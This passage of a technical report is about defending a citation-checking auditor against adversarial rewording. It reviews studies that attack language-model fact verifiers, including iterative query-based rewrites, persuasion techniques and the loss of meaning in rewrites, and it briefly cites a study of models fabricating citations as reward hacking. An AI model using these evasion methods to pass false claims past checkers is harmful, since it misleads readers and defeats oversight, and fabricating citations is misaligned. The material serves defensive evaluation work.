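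The tester should give credit for a pair only when both verdicts are right. A verifier that flags everything or passes everything then scores zero, and a stricter prompt helps only if it makes the verifier better at telling true claims from false ones. The tester should still report the two error rates separately for each class, because an average can hide a serious weakness in one class. With 200 false claims in a class, a measured catch rate of 90% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. With 50, the margin is about eight points, which is small enough to find a large weakness but too large to compare two good verifiers.

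Running the test once without the sources is also worthwhile. If a model can still separate the true claims from the false ones, either the wording reveals the answers or the claims are common knowledge, and the tester should rewrite them. Having people write some of the claims reduces the risk that the wording reveals the answers. MisciteBench could supply much of the material, since its 6,350 miscitations could be paired with its corrected statements.

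Invented errors may not resemble the ones authors make, so the test set also needs real citations that people have checked against their sources. Testers should run the set on the whole auditor as well as on the verifier alone, because the retrieval step may miss the sentence that refutes a claim. To test the auditor's lookups, the set should also include citations to retracted papers and citations that present reviews as original experiments.

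The test needs repeating whenever the underlying model changes. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any in these studies and may do considerably better, but a newer model is not always more accurate. In Verma's test, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning caught fewer wrong pages than the older GPT-5. A fixed set of test cases also covers only the weaknesses its makers thought of, and an attacker who keeps rewriting a claim until it passes may find others.

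## Attacking one's own auditor and retraining on what gets through

A fixed set of test claims shows whether a verifier still makes known mistakes. To test it against deliberate rewording, a defender has to rewrite miscitations that the auditor already catches and count how many now pass. The defender can then add the successful rewrites to the verifier's training data and hope that it catches similar ones later. Nearly all the evidence on both steps comes from fact-checking.

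### Early attacks on fact-checkers

Systems built for the FEVER dataset look for Wikipedia sentences that support or refute a short claim. Thorne and Vlachos wrote 65 rules that transform the dataset's most common sentence patterns (*Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, 2019). Some rules only reword a claim, so that "X was directed by Y" becomes "Y is the director of X". Others negate it, which reverses the correct verdict. These changes lowered the accuracy of six systems by 11 to 29 percentage points.

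Attack claims can themselves be faulty. If a rewrite is gibberish, or has the wrong label, a system that "fails" on it has done nothing wrong. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, therefore proposed two scores that discount faulty attacks. Let *c*<sub>a</sub> be the share of attacker *a*'s claims that are grammatical and correctly labeled, and let *f*(*s*, *a*) be system *s*'s score on that attacker's claims, where a point usually requires both the right verdict and the right evidence. Then:

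potency(*a*) = *c*<sub>a</sub> × the average of 1 − *f*(*s*, *a*) over all systems

resilience(*s*) = Σ<sub>a</sub> *c*<sub>a</sub> *f*(*s*, *a*) / Σ<sub>a</sub> *c*<sub>a</sub>

An attacker who causes errors on 80% of claims, but writes faulty claims half the time, has a potency of only 40%.

*The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition later that year that used both scores. Teams built fact-checkers, attacked each other's, and could then repair their own. Attackers could try out 50 claims twice a day on eight systems. The best score on ordinary claims was 68%, while the highest resilience of any system was 37.3%. Only one team submitted a repair, which raised its system's resilience from 32.9% to 36.6%. That team had also been an attacker and had designed the repair around its own attacks, so even this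 small gain may not extend to unfamiliar attacks.

As of 2025, published defenses addressed only 13 of the 53 attacks counted in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*. Thirty-eight of the attacks change the claim, 13 change the evidence, and two build new pairs of claim and evidence in which the usual verbal clues no longer predict the verdict. Among the attacks on claims, 22 alter characters or words and 16 write whole new sentences. Whole-sentence rewriting is the greater worry for citations, because a human reader would notice misspellings and strange characters in a paper.

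### How AtomEval counts only attacks that keep the false claim

Language models can rewrite whole sentences fluently, but they often change what a sentence asserts. Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured in *AtomEval* how much this inflates reported attack success rates. They took 400 claims that FEVER labels as refuted and had GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B each rewrite every claim in five ways, producing 4,000 rewrites. Both models saw the evidence but got no feedback from the verifiers under attack.

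The verifiers were a version of Gemma-7B and a version of BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, both trained on FEVER. Each was tested only on the claims it had correctly refuted before they were rewritten: 375 for Gemma-7B and 331 for BERT.

For *N* such claims, let *C*<sub>i</sub> be the original claim, *C*′<sub>i</sub> the rewrite, *E*<sub>i</sub> the evidence and *V* the verifier's verdict. The expression **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

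raw success = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> **1**[*V*(*C*′<sub>i</sub>, *E*<sub>i</sub>) ≠ refuted]

valid success = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> **1**[*V*(*C*′<sub>i</sub>, *E*<sub>i</sub>) ≠ refuted] × *H*(*C*<sub>i</sub>, *C*′<sub>i</sub>)

The factor *H* is 1 if the rewrite still makes the original false claim and 0 otherwise. To compute it, a language model splits the original claim into elementary facts, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any details that affect its truth, such as dates or negations. An NLI model then checks whether the rewrite, which may add material, entails every fact, and a few fixed rules compare dates, quantities and words such as "only".

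One false claim was "Danger UXB is a desk", but the evidence describes a British television series. GPT-4.1, told to leave out or weaken details, changed the claim to "Danger UXB is a television series." The verifier stopped refuting it, so the rewrite counts as a raw success. But the new claim is true, so the verifier was right and *H* is 0.

The table gives raw and valid success for every combination.

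| Type of rewrite | Rewriting model | Gemma-7B: raw → valid | BERT: raw → valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded or conversational | GPT-4.1 | 17.07% → 2.40% | 12.69% → 10.27% |
| | Mistral-7B | 40.53% → 4.80% | 25.68% → 9.67% |
| Complex (several propositions, dates or ambiguous names) | GPT-4.1 | 8.00% → 7.47% | 57.10% → 51.66% |
| | Mistral-7B | 68.27% → 8.80% | 90.03% → 15.11% |
| Mixed with other facts | GPT-4.1 | 16.53% → 8.27% | 31.12% → 13.29% |
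| | Mistral-7B | 37.07% → 4.27% | 58.61% → 14.20% |
| Details omitted or weakened | GPT-4.1 | 41.07% → 2.13% | 25.08% → 1.51% |
| | Mistral-7B | 78.40% → 0.27% | 49.85% → 0.00% |
| Unsupported detail added | GPT-4.1 | 2.93% → 2.93% | 11.18% → 11.18% |
| | Mistral-7B | 41.87% → 6.67% | 38.97% → 12.69% |

Mistral-7B's omissions changed Gemma-7B's verdict on 294 of the 375 claims, but only one of those 294 rewrites still made the original false claim. Counting changed verdicts without checking meaning therefore makes omission look like the most dangerous attack on Gemma-7B. GPT-4.1's complex rewrites are a more serious threat, since they nearly always preserved the false claim and succeeded against BERT 51.66% of the time. They succeeded against Gemma-7B only 7.47% of the time, so an attack that defeats one verifier may achieve little against another.

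Raw success is also a poor guide to which model attacks better. Mistral-7B beats GPT-4.1 in all ten comparisons on raw success, but in only five on valid success. Common text-quality checks do not fix this. When Cen and colleagues kept only rewrites that a standard measure rated as similar in meaning to the original, GPT-4.1's success with omissions against Gemma-7B fell only from 41.07% to 40.27%, although just 2.13% were valid.

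Two experts checked 400 rewrites by hand and found that about a fifth of those that passed the automatic check had changed the claim, so the valid rates are somewhat too high. On the other hand, each rewriting model had only one attempt per claim and type, and a persistent attacker would have more.

Cen and colleagues ran a small test of how much the apparent success depended on changing the claim. They took 40 rewrites that had changed a verdict but lost the original claim, 20 for each verifier, and had GPT-4.1 restore the missing meaning with as few edits as possible. All 40 then passed the automatic check, but only nine still changed the verdict, seven with BERT and two with Gemma-7B. The editing instructions did not mention the verifier, so an editor that was also trying to mislead it might have preserved more of the changed verdicts.

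### Adapting the measure to citations

The formulas count any verdict other than "refuted" as a success for the attack. A citation auditor that passes a claim only when the source positively supports it would stop any rewrite that only changes the verdict to "not enough information". AtomEval's figures don't show how many rewrites did this. Its training data appear to contain only supported and refuted claims, so the two verifiers may not have been able to return "not enough information" at all.

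Many of the omission attacks would also be harmless in a citation, because weakening a false claim until the source supports it removes the miscitation. In the walking trial, someone could soften the overstated causal claim "regular evening walks lengthen sleep" to "regular walkers slept longer". An auditor should pass that sentence, since it no longer makes the causal claim the deceiver wanted.

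AtomEval starts from false claims, so removing a detail often removes the error. But a deceiver can start from a true claim and make it false by dropping a limit, as in the walking trial example. The near-zero rates for omission don't measure this kind of attack.

AtomEval's test of validity is also too narrow for citations, because it requires the rewrite to keep one particular falsehood. In another example, the original claim dated the 2007 film *Reign Over Me* to 2010. Mistral-7B's rewrite gave the correct year but added that, according to insiders, filming took place in 2005. AtomEval rejects this as an attack because the 2010 date is gone. But the evidence doesn't mention 2005, so a citation auditor that passed the sentence would be making a false acceptance. A deceiver may not care which unsupported statement gets through, as long as it serves the same purpose.

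A defender could adapt the formula by taking *N* miscitations that the auditor *A* already catches and rewriting each one with its source *S*<sub>i</sub> unchanged:

citation attack success = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> **1**[*A*(*C*′<sub>i</sub>, *S*<sub>i</sub>) = supported] × *U*(*C*′<sub>i</sub>, *S*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *U* is 1 if people who read the source agree that it does not support the rewritten claim. Human judgment matters here because an NLI model might share the verifier's weaknesses and discard the attacks that the defender needs to see. If abstentions go through without review, the defender should count them as successful attacks too.

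This version would still count the rewrites in which GPT-4.1 added an unsupported detail, all of which kept the original false claim. An auditor that checks every part of a claim has two reasons to reject such a rewrite, the false claim and the added detail, but one that checks only the main assertion may miss both.

### Attackers who can try again

An attacker with feedback does better than one who has to guess. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked three fact-checkers that use language models to search the web for evidence. They had GPT-4o rewrite 1,642 claims, about half of them true, over several rounds. After each round, they tested the rewrites on a substitute fact-checker and used the results to guide the next revision. They then tested the final rewrites on the three target fact-checkers, which they had not used during the revisions.

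The attack succeeded 36.6% of the time against the substitute and 18.8%, 19.5% and 31.4% of the time against the three targets. Simpler attacks that garbled letters or sounds succeeded between 4.3% and 12.1% of the time. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one system and keep much of its effectiveness against another. As in AtomEval, preserving the meaning made a large difference. When Ou and colleagues turned off the check on meaning during revision, the share of changed verdicts rose slightly, from 42.1% to 43.3%, but valid successes fell from 36.6% to 23.1%.

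These rates include true claims that the systems came to judge false, so they do not measure how often false claims passed. The final check on meaning was also looser than AtomEval's, because it accepted rewrites that did not contradict the original. People reviewed the doubtful ones. Some rewrites worked by misdirecting the web search, which is less of a danger to an auditor that goes directly to a named source. But that auditor still has to search within the source, and a rewrite could lead it to the wrong paragraph.

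Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) measured the value of feedback more directly in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*. They had a small language model rewrite claims using persuasion techniques, such as slogans, appeals to popularity and vague wording. They started with 23 techniques and kept the 15 that usually did not change whether a claim was true. The test claims came from FEVER and from FEVEROUS, a similar dataset with longer claims and more evidence. The main verifier was RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, which received the correct evidence for each claim.

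An attacker who picked a technique at random got 7.0% of the false claims past the verifier on FEVER and 3.9% on FEVEROUS. An attacker who could query the verifier and use the most effective of the 15 versions of each claim got 75.9% and 43.4% past it, respectively. These rates cover only claims that the verifier had judged correctly before they were rewritten.

Much of this difference comes from having 15 attempts. If each version had an independent 7.0% chance of passing, at least one of the 15 would pass with probability 1 − 0.93<sup>15</sup>, or 66%. At 3.9%, the probability would be 45%. Both are close to the measured results. A defender who tests one rewrite per claim and finds that 7% pass may therefore have an auditor that fails most of the time against someone who keeps trying.

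The 75.9% figure probably overstates the share of false claims that pass with their meaning intact. In human checks, each retained technique preserved the correct label more than 80% of the time, so a fair number of rewrites may still have become too vague to verify. An attacker who chooses the best of 15 will tend to choose those. Vague wording was the most effective technique, with success rates of 38% on FEVER and 15% on FEVEROUS when used alone. It would also look the most normal in a research paper.

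The same rewriting often made the verifier reject true claims. When the rewriting used a randomly chosen technique, the verifier rejected 39.2% of the true claims on FEVER and 44.9% on FEVEROUS. An auditor with this weakness would wrongly reject some citations by honest authors with a lively style, and that harm would be more immediate than any drop in the share of bad citations it catches.

Cen et al., Ou et al. and Leite et al. all left out claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. That is a large omission for citation checking, because sources often don't address the claim attached to them. The walking trial, for example, has no data on people under 65, so it cannot contradict a claim about them. A verifier has to notice that support is missing, and these experiments do not show how well verifiers do this after rewording.

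### Whether retraining helps

*Adversarial NLI* set the pattern for retraining on successful attacks. In each of its three rounds, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave people a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and asked them to write a sentence that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. The writers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and had up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other people checked the successful sentences. The researchers then trained a new model on the results and had people attack it in the next round.

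Fooling the model became harder. The share of sentences that misled the model and passed the human check fell from 18.33% in the first round to 8.07% in the second, and was 8.60% in the third. The average number of attempts per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4. But the researchers also made changes other than retraining. After the first round they replaced BERT with the stronger RoBERTa, added FEVER to its training data, and began picking the model that attackers faced at random from several. The third round also used more varied passages. The drop in successful attacks is encouraging, but nobody can say how much of it came from retraining.

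BERT's scores on each round's test set show more clearly how far the benefit extends.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary NLI data | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| With round 1 added | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| With rounds 1 and 2 added | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| With all three rounds added | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

With three labels, guessing would score 33%. This model scored zero on the first test set because that set contains only sentences it got wrong. Adding a round of data to BERT's training raised its score on that round's test by 13 to 44 points, but raised its scores on later rounds' tests by at most about 4. Training BERT on the first two rounds raised its score on the third only to the level of guessing.

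The later tests contain only sentences that misled a RoBERTa model already trained on the earlier rounds, so they exaggerate how often a retrained model would fail in practice. But they show that attackers found mistakes in the retrained model that the earlier data had done little to prevent.

More rounds may produce broader gains. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) ran 20 rounds on a small set of passages. Models trained on the resulting data made 26% fewer errors on an expert-curated test set than models trained on sentences that people had written without trying to mislead a model.

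*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a large study that randomly assigned people either to write questions that would fool a model or to write questions without one. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets but worse on a varied collection of questions from other fields. The equivalent for a citation auditor would be a verifier that resists clever rewording but makes more mistakes on ordinary citations, which are nearly all of what it checks.

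### Retraining without human writers

Human attackers are expensive, and language models can now do much of their work. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *VAULT*, automated the whole loop for a small RoBERTa model:

1. Find examples in the training data that resemble a given passage.
2. Show them to a language model, which writes a new sentence with a chosen label.
3. Keep the sentence only if RoBERTa misclassifies it.
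4. Keep it only if three other language models all agree with the chosen label.
5. Retrain RoBERTa on a mixture of old and new examples, and repeat.

Retraining includes the old examples because a model trained only on attacks can lose some of its original ability. RoBERTa's accuracy rose by about four points on SNLI, to 92.60%, and by about six points on Adversarial NLI, from 75.04%. It rose most on MultiNLI, a dataset with more varied text, from 54.67% to 71.99%.

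The result on Adversarial NLI is hard to reconcile with earlier work. VAULT's model started at 75.04%, whereas Nie and colleagues reported 31.1% for a RoBERTa model trained on both SNLI and MultiNLI. VAULT's model also started with a higher score on Adversarial NLI than on MultiNLI, which is odd because people wrote Adversarial NLI to be difficult. The improvements may be real, but the absolute scores don't reliably predict how such a verifier would perform elsewhere.

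Requiring all three judges to agree produced a smaller but better training set. In a comparison on SNLI, one judge accepted 16,147 examples, and the retrained model scored 91.02%. Two judges accepted 9,312 examples and the score rose to 91.49%; with three, the figures were 6,438 and 92.13%. Correct labels evidently mattered more than the number of examples, although the scores differ by only about one percentage point.

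Unanimous filtering has a serious drawback for security. If a language model writes a false claim that fools both RoBERTa and one of the judges, that judge disagrees with the correct label, and the system discards the claim as mislabeled. The filter therefore tends to remove attacks that work on several models at once, which are the ones a defender most needs. People could recover some of them by checking a sample of the discarded claims against their sources.

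Another approach makes a verifier rely less on clues in the wording without training it on the attacks. CLEVER, for example, subtracts the output of a model that sees only the claim from that of a model that sees both the claim and the evidence. According to *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, it raised BERT's accuracy on three of the 2019 types of attack by about ten points, although it was not designed to counter them. This may help with clues in the wording, but it offers no obvious protection when the model misreads how two facts in the source relate.

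None of this work retrained a verifier on reworded citations and then tested it against new attackers. Kazoom and colleagues tested on fixed benchmarks. Ou and colleagues recommend training on pairs of original and rewritten claims but did not try it, and Leite and colleagues left defenses for later work. An operator can retrain a small public NLI model like the one at BibAgent's early exit, but may not be able to retrain a commercial reasoning model. The operator can put examples of attacks in the prompt instead, but Aarnes and Setty found that this made a model reject more true claims as well.

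### What a guarantee would cover

Testing can find attacks that work but cannot prove that none remain. If ten words in a claim each have four possible synonyms, there are 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly ten million, ways to write it. Certified robustness aims to replace such searching with a mathematical guarantee. For a claim *C* and a defined set *B*(*C*) of permitted rewrites, it proves that the verdict stays the same throughout the set:

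*V*(*C*′, *E*) = *V*(*C*, *E*) for every *C*′ in *B*(*C*)

None of the defenses listed in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* offers a guarantee of this kind.

For citations, the set is hard to define. A fixed list of synonyms is precise enough for a proof, but it leaves out most of what an attacker can do, including the complex rewrites that worked best against BERT. A set of "all rewrites with the same meaning" would cover more, but nobody can list its members, and AtomEval's automatic check shows how often a model misjudges whether a rewrite belongs in it.

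Certification would do harm if it covered too broad a set of substitutions. A verifier should change its verdict when "was associated with" becomes "lengthens", or when 24 minutes becomes 42, and a guarantee that treated those changes as harmless would ensure that the verifier accepted false claims. Certification could still be useful for narrow changes, such as different spellings of a number or interchangeable names for the same drug.

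### Testing a repaired auditor

Rerunning old attacks on a retrained verifier mainly shows whether it has learned to handle those attacks. This is not enough, because BERT's scores rose a lot on the rounds in its training data but only a little on later ones. The new test needs an attacker who knows what has changed and can respond to it. For example, if the auditor now puts each claim into a standard form before checking it, the attacker should look for claims whose meaning changes in that step. If a new component detects vague wording, the attacker should write precise falsehoods.

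Hiding how the auditor works from the testers would make the result look better, but the protection might last only until someone worked out or guessed the method. BibAgent's published description already reveals a great deal about how it works. Informed testers also give the operator a more cautious estimate, because outsiders will usually know less.

A fair comparison attacks the old and new versions with equal effort:

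- The operator fixes the whole auditor in advance, including the retrieval step, the threshold and the treatment of abstentions.
- The attackers receive a full description of each version and the same number of attempts per claim.
- They start from new miscitations, and at least some of them have contributed nothing to the training data.
- People who have not seen the verdicts decide whether the source supports each successful rewrite.
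- The operator runs both versions on ordinary citations as well, to see whether false flags have increased.

The report should give the success rate after one, five and fifteen attempts, since a single figure can hide the kind of jump that Leite and colleagues found. It should also give the number of claims. If attackers fail on all of 100 claims, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If the new version passes fewer attacks only because it rejects more citations overall, the operator could probably have achieved the same by raising the old version's threshold.

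## Setting the rule for accepting, flagging and abstaining

Raising the acceptance threshold is the simplest defense an operator has, because it needs no new model or retraining. How far to raise it depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and on what happens to citations the auditor leaves undecided.

### Two meanings of "conservative"

Developers often describe a decision rule as conservative, but the word can mean two different things. It can mean that the rule doesn't accept doubtful citations, or that it doesn't flag them, to avoid wrongly accusing an author.

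Li and colleagues reasonably warn that people could use a miscitation detector to harass others or attack their reputations, and that false flags may fall more heavily on some disciplines, writing styles and non-native authors. BibAgent therefore abstains when its evidence is weak, and Li and colleagues say that nobody should use its verdicts as the sole basis for sanctions. These precautions protect honest authors. But a deceiver often needs only to avoid a flag, so an abstention that nobody follows up helps them as much as an acceptance.

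Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, are conservative in the other sense. Their system for checking scientific claims assumes this order of costs:

cost of false support > cost of false refutation > cost of abstaining = 0

If abstaining carries no penalty, the system minimizes its expected penalty by always abstaining, because any verdict might be wrong. It gives verdicts only because its operator also sets the share of claims it must answer. A zero penalty for abstaining is also the assumption that helps an attacker most.

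A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Let *p* be the probability that the source supports the claim. Suppose that accepting an unsupported citation costs 20 units, flagging a supported one costs 5, and having a person settle an undecided one costs 1. The expected costs are:

- accept: 20(1 − *p*)
- flag: 5*p*
- abstain: 1

Accepting has the lowest expected loss when *p* is above 0.95, flagging when it is below 0.2, and abstaining in between. If nobody reviews the undecided citations and the journal prints them anyway, abstaining has the same expected loss as accepting, 20(1 − *p*), and a deceiver only has to get *p* above 0.2. An operator who knows there will be no review should drop the "undecidable" verdict and flag everything below 0.8, the point at which accepting and flagging have the same expected loss.

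### Two ways BibAgent can accept too easily

When BibAgent exits early, the small NLI model's verdict is final, and the large reasoning model never checks the citation. This applies to both acceptances and contradictions, but only a false flag gives anyone a reason to contest it. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) reports that cascades like this, which combine a small model with a stronger one, can be more fragile under attack than the stronger model alone.

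*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) reports a first-stage failure that involved no attacker. The study checked whether citations written by language models existed. It first looked them up in a database, then had a language model with web search re-examine only those the lookup had not confirmed. This seemed safe because, on earlier data, re-examination had disagreed with only 4.3% of the confirmed citations. On a new set, a blind check by hand found that 8 of 20 confirmed citations were fabricated.

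Naboulsi then had the language model re-examine 6,852 confirmed citations, and it classified 26.8% of them as fabricated. Some of those classifications are probably wrong, since the hand check confirmed only 80% of the model's fabrication verdicts. Naboulsi discovered the problem because the study's plan, fixed in advance, called for an amendment if disagreement exceeded 8%. A citation auditor's operator could set a similar limit for early acceptances.

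BibAgent's other weakness is that it takes the highest score over many windows, so each window is another chance for a false entailment. Three paragraphs of six sentences each yield 12 windows. If each window has a 1% chance of a false entailment and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup> = 11.4%

Three paragraphs of ten sentences yield 24 windows, and the chance of at least one error rises to 21.4%. The real figures should be lower because neighboring windows share two of their three sentences and will tend to produce the same errors. However the errors are related, the chance for 12 windows is between 1% (if they all coincide) and 12%. If the errors were independent, keeping the chance for all 12 windows to 1% would require an error rate of about 0.08% per window.

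Sources with long paragraphs therefore get a more lenient check. They also produce more false flags, because BibAgent takes the highest contradiction score in the same way. The operator can correct for this by basing the threshold on the highest scores that unsupported citations receive, since those scores already reflect the number of windows.

### Five verifiers with different standards

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) set a threshold this way in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, after comparing five verifiers at their usual settings. They used 208 claim-passage pairs from SciFact, a dataset of expert-labeled scientific claims. In 71 pairs, the passage did not support the claim.

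| Verifier | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check attributions | 90% | 54% |
| The checker built into OpenScholar, a literature-search system | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 92% |
| RAGAS, a toolkit for scoring AI answers against their sources | 30% | 96% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 97% |

DeBERTa-NLI passed only 2 of the 71 unsupported claims. BibAgent uses the same type of model for its early exit, so the early exit may seldom let an ordinary false claim through. The result is much weaker evidence about a claim that someone has reworded until it passes.

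The verifiers differ more in strictness than in their ability to tell supported claims from unsupported ones. For the three that give continuous scores, Goo and colleagues calculated how often a supported claim scores higher than an unsupported one. The rate was 88% for AttrScore, 90% for DeBERTa and 87% for GPT-4o, with overlapping margins of error. Goo and colleagues chose AttrScore because it is cheap to run.

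They also chose AttrScore because it rarely rejects a sound citation, a property they call "the safety axis". Elsewhere in the paper, the term means the share of unsupported citations caught. These are the two meanings of "conservative" again, and AttrScore does well on only one of them. On a separate set of 802 pairs, it accepted 94% of supported claims but caught only 48% of unsupported ones.

Goo and colleagues then ran the verifiers on answers from four open language models, used alone or within OpenScholar or PaperQA2, a similar system. The share of citations counted as unsupported ranged from about 3% to 18%. For the same answers, the strictest verifier's share was three to six times the most lenient one's. A publisher could therefore report a much lower share of unsupported citations just by switching verifiers.

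The verifiers also disagreed about which citations to flag. For two verifiers, let *a* be the number of citations that both flag, and let *b* and *c* be the numbers that only one or the other flags. Their agreement on flags is

2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

On 300 cited sentences, this was between 0.27 and 0.30 for each pair among AttrScore, DeBERTa and GPT-4o. Agreement on what to accept was at least 0.90.

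Part of this disagreement comes from a difference in strictness. The published rates imply that AttrScore flagged about 13 sentences and DeBERTa 53, with 9 flagged by both. Even if DeBERTa had flagged all 13 of AttrScore's sentences, their agreement would have been only 0.39. But GPT-4o flagged about 20 sentences and shared only 5 with AttrScore, when their agreement could have been as high as 0.79. Those two seem to flag different citations, though with so few flags, the margin of error for their agreement runs from 0.08 to 0.50.

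### A threshold with a guaranteed catch rate

Goo and colleagues set their threshold by split conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns scores from an imperfect model into a guarantee. The operator chooses a target catch rate, written 1 − α, and proceeds as follows:

1. Collect *n* unsupported citations that people have labeled.
2. Run the verifier on each and sort the support scores from lowest to highest.
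3. Calculate *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Set the threshold τ to the *k*th score, and flag every new citation that scores τ or less.

With 25 labeled citations and a 90% target, (25 + 1) × 0.9 = 23.4, which rounds up to 24. The threshold is the 24th lowest score, which is the second highest.

This works if a new unsupported citation is exchangeable with the other 25, meaning that all 26 are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 26 ranks. The auditor flags it if its rank is 24 or lower, which happens with probability 24/26, or 92.3%. In simulations with 25 calibration scores, Goo and colleagues measured a rate of 92.2%. With the threshold at the ordinary 90th percentile, without the correction in step 3, only 84.8% were caught. With 200 scores, the two methods gave almost the same result.

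The guarantee holds even if the verifier is inaccurate, but a poor verifier reaches the same catch rate by flagging more sound citations, and the guarantee does not limit how many. A target of 90% requires at least 9 labeled citations, and 99% requires at least 99. With fewer, *k* is larger than *n*, and the auditor would have to flag everything.

The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 25 citations in the set, about 27% of possible sets give a threshold whose true catch rate is below 90%. With 200, nearly half do, but few give a catch rate below 86%.

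### When a 90% target catches 37%

Goo and colleagues calibrated their threshold on QASA, a set of questions about research papers. Their unsupported examples paired a claim with another passage from the same paper. For the walking trial, that might mean pairing the claim about sleep with a paragraph on recruiting participants. Such pairs are easy to reject, and AttrScore gave them an average support score of 0.20.

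The threshold was then tested on SciFact's 71 unsupported claims, whose passages are on topic but contradict them. These claims had an average score of 0.50. The threshold set to catch 90% of unsupported claims caught 37%, with a margin of error from 26% to 48%. Thresholds set to catch 94% and 98% caught 44% and 61%.

The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that the new claims are exchangeable with the old ones, and they were not. Goo and colleagues think SciFact's claims are close to the hardest an auditor would ordinarily see, and they expect real catch rates to fall between the two results. A deliberate miscitation could be even harder to catch.

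Recalibrating on the harder claims raised the threshold from 0.42 to 0.83 and brought the catch rate back to 90%, but Goo and colleagues report no separate test of the new threshold. The new threshold would flag about 46% of the citations in the AI-written answers, while the original flagged 2.5% to 6.1%, depending on which system wrote the answers.

Goo and colleagues advise operators to label at least 200 flagged citations from their own system and recalibrate on those. Taken literally, this would not fix the threshold. Every flagged citation scores at or below the old threshold, so a new one drawn from those scores cannot be higher. The operator needs to sample from all citations, including those that passed, which takes much more work. If 8% of citations are unsupported, finding 200 unsupported ones means checking about 2,500 citations.

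### Why an attacker defeats recalibration

Recalibration works when the change in citations has nothing to do with the threshold. An auditor that moves from medicine to law will meet different errors, but they stay much the same while the operator labels a new sample. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, give a bound for how much a mismatch can cost. Applied to an auditor, it is

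catch rate ≥ 1 − α − TV

Here TV is the total variation distance between the calibration cases and the new ones, meaning the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. Calibrating on a fresh sample from the new field brings it close to zero.

Attackers adapt to the threshold. If the operator raises it from 0.42 to 0.83, an attacker who can query the auditor will keep rewriting a citation until it scores 0.84. The sample the operator used to set the new threshold is then out of date, because its citations were written to beat the old one. Repeated attempts also break exchangeability directly, because the attacker submits only the highest-scoring version.

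Mahrous and Di Pietro study this kind of feedback in general, including loan applicants who adapt to a credit rule. They measure its strength by *L*, the most that the distribution of cases can shift per unit of change in the model. When *L* is below 1, a guarantee is possible, but the data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − *L*)<sup>2</sup>, so *L* = 0.5 requires four times as much data as *L* = 0, and *L* = 0.9 requires a hundred times as much. When *L* is 1 or more, no method can guarantee the target in every such environment and still always give informative answers. An auditor that left every citation undecided would be giving uninformative answers.

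This is a worst-case theorem about systems that settle into a stable state, and nobody appears to have measured *L* for a citation auditor. But an attacker can rewrite a sentence in seconds, while an operator may need weeks to label a new sample.

An overall catch rate can also hide the problem. Suppose deceivers write 5% of the unsupported citations, and the auditor misses all of these but still catches 90% of the rest. The overall rate falls only from 90% to 85.5%, which an operator might attribute to chance.

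### Calibrating on simulated attacks

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024), in *Strategic Conformal Prediction*, build the attacker's response into the calibration. In place of each case's ordinary score, they use its worst score over a stated set of alterations. An auditor could apply this by generating several rewrites of each unsupported claim and keeping the highest support score among them:

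*s*<sub>i</sub><sup>max</sup> = max *s*(*C*′, *S*<sub>i</sub>), over every rewrite *C*′ of claim *C*<sub>i</sub> in the set

The operator then sorts these maxima and takes the *k*th as before. With 25 claims and five versions of each, the threshold is the 24th of 25 maxima. This threshold guarantees at least the target catch rate for any version in the set the attacker chooses, as long as every rewrite leaves the claim unsupported.

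Csillag and colleagues suggest using language models to simulate how people will respond. They also show that if the real response is not among those simulated, the catch rate can fall by up to the average total variation distance between the real alteration and the closest simulated one. This bound is weak for wording, because a person can write a sentence that the simulator would almost never produce, which puts the distance near 1 and allows the catch rate to fall to zero. The method still seems worth using, because a threshold set using known attacks is better than one set without them, but its guarantee covers only the attacks that the operator thought to simulate.

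The same paper shows how to calibrate separately for different groups of cases and, where groups overlap, use the highest of their thresholds. An auditor cannot know in advance whether a citation contains a changed number or a false causal claim, so it would have to apply the highest threshold to every citation. This would prevent good results on easy errors from hiding poor results on subtle ones, but it would also produce more false flags.

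Other conformal methods for adversarial inputs assume a limit on how far the attacker can change the input. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) restores the guarantee for images whose pixel values have changed by no more than a set distance. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) lists several related methods, some of which add random noise to inputs or formally verify the network. These methods have the same problem as certified robustness, because a reworded claim has no obvious equivalent of that distance.

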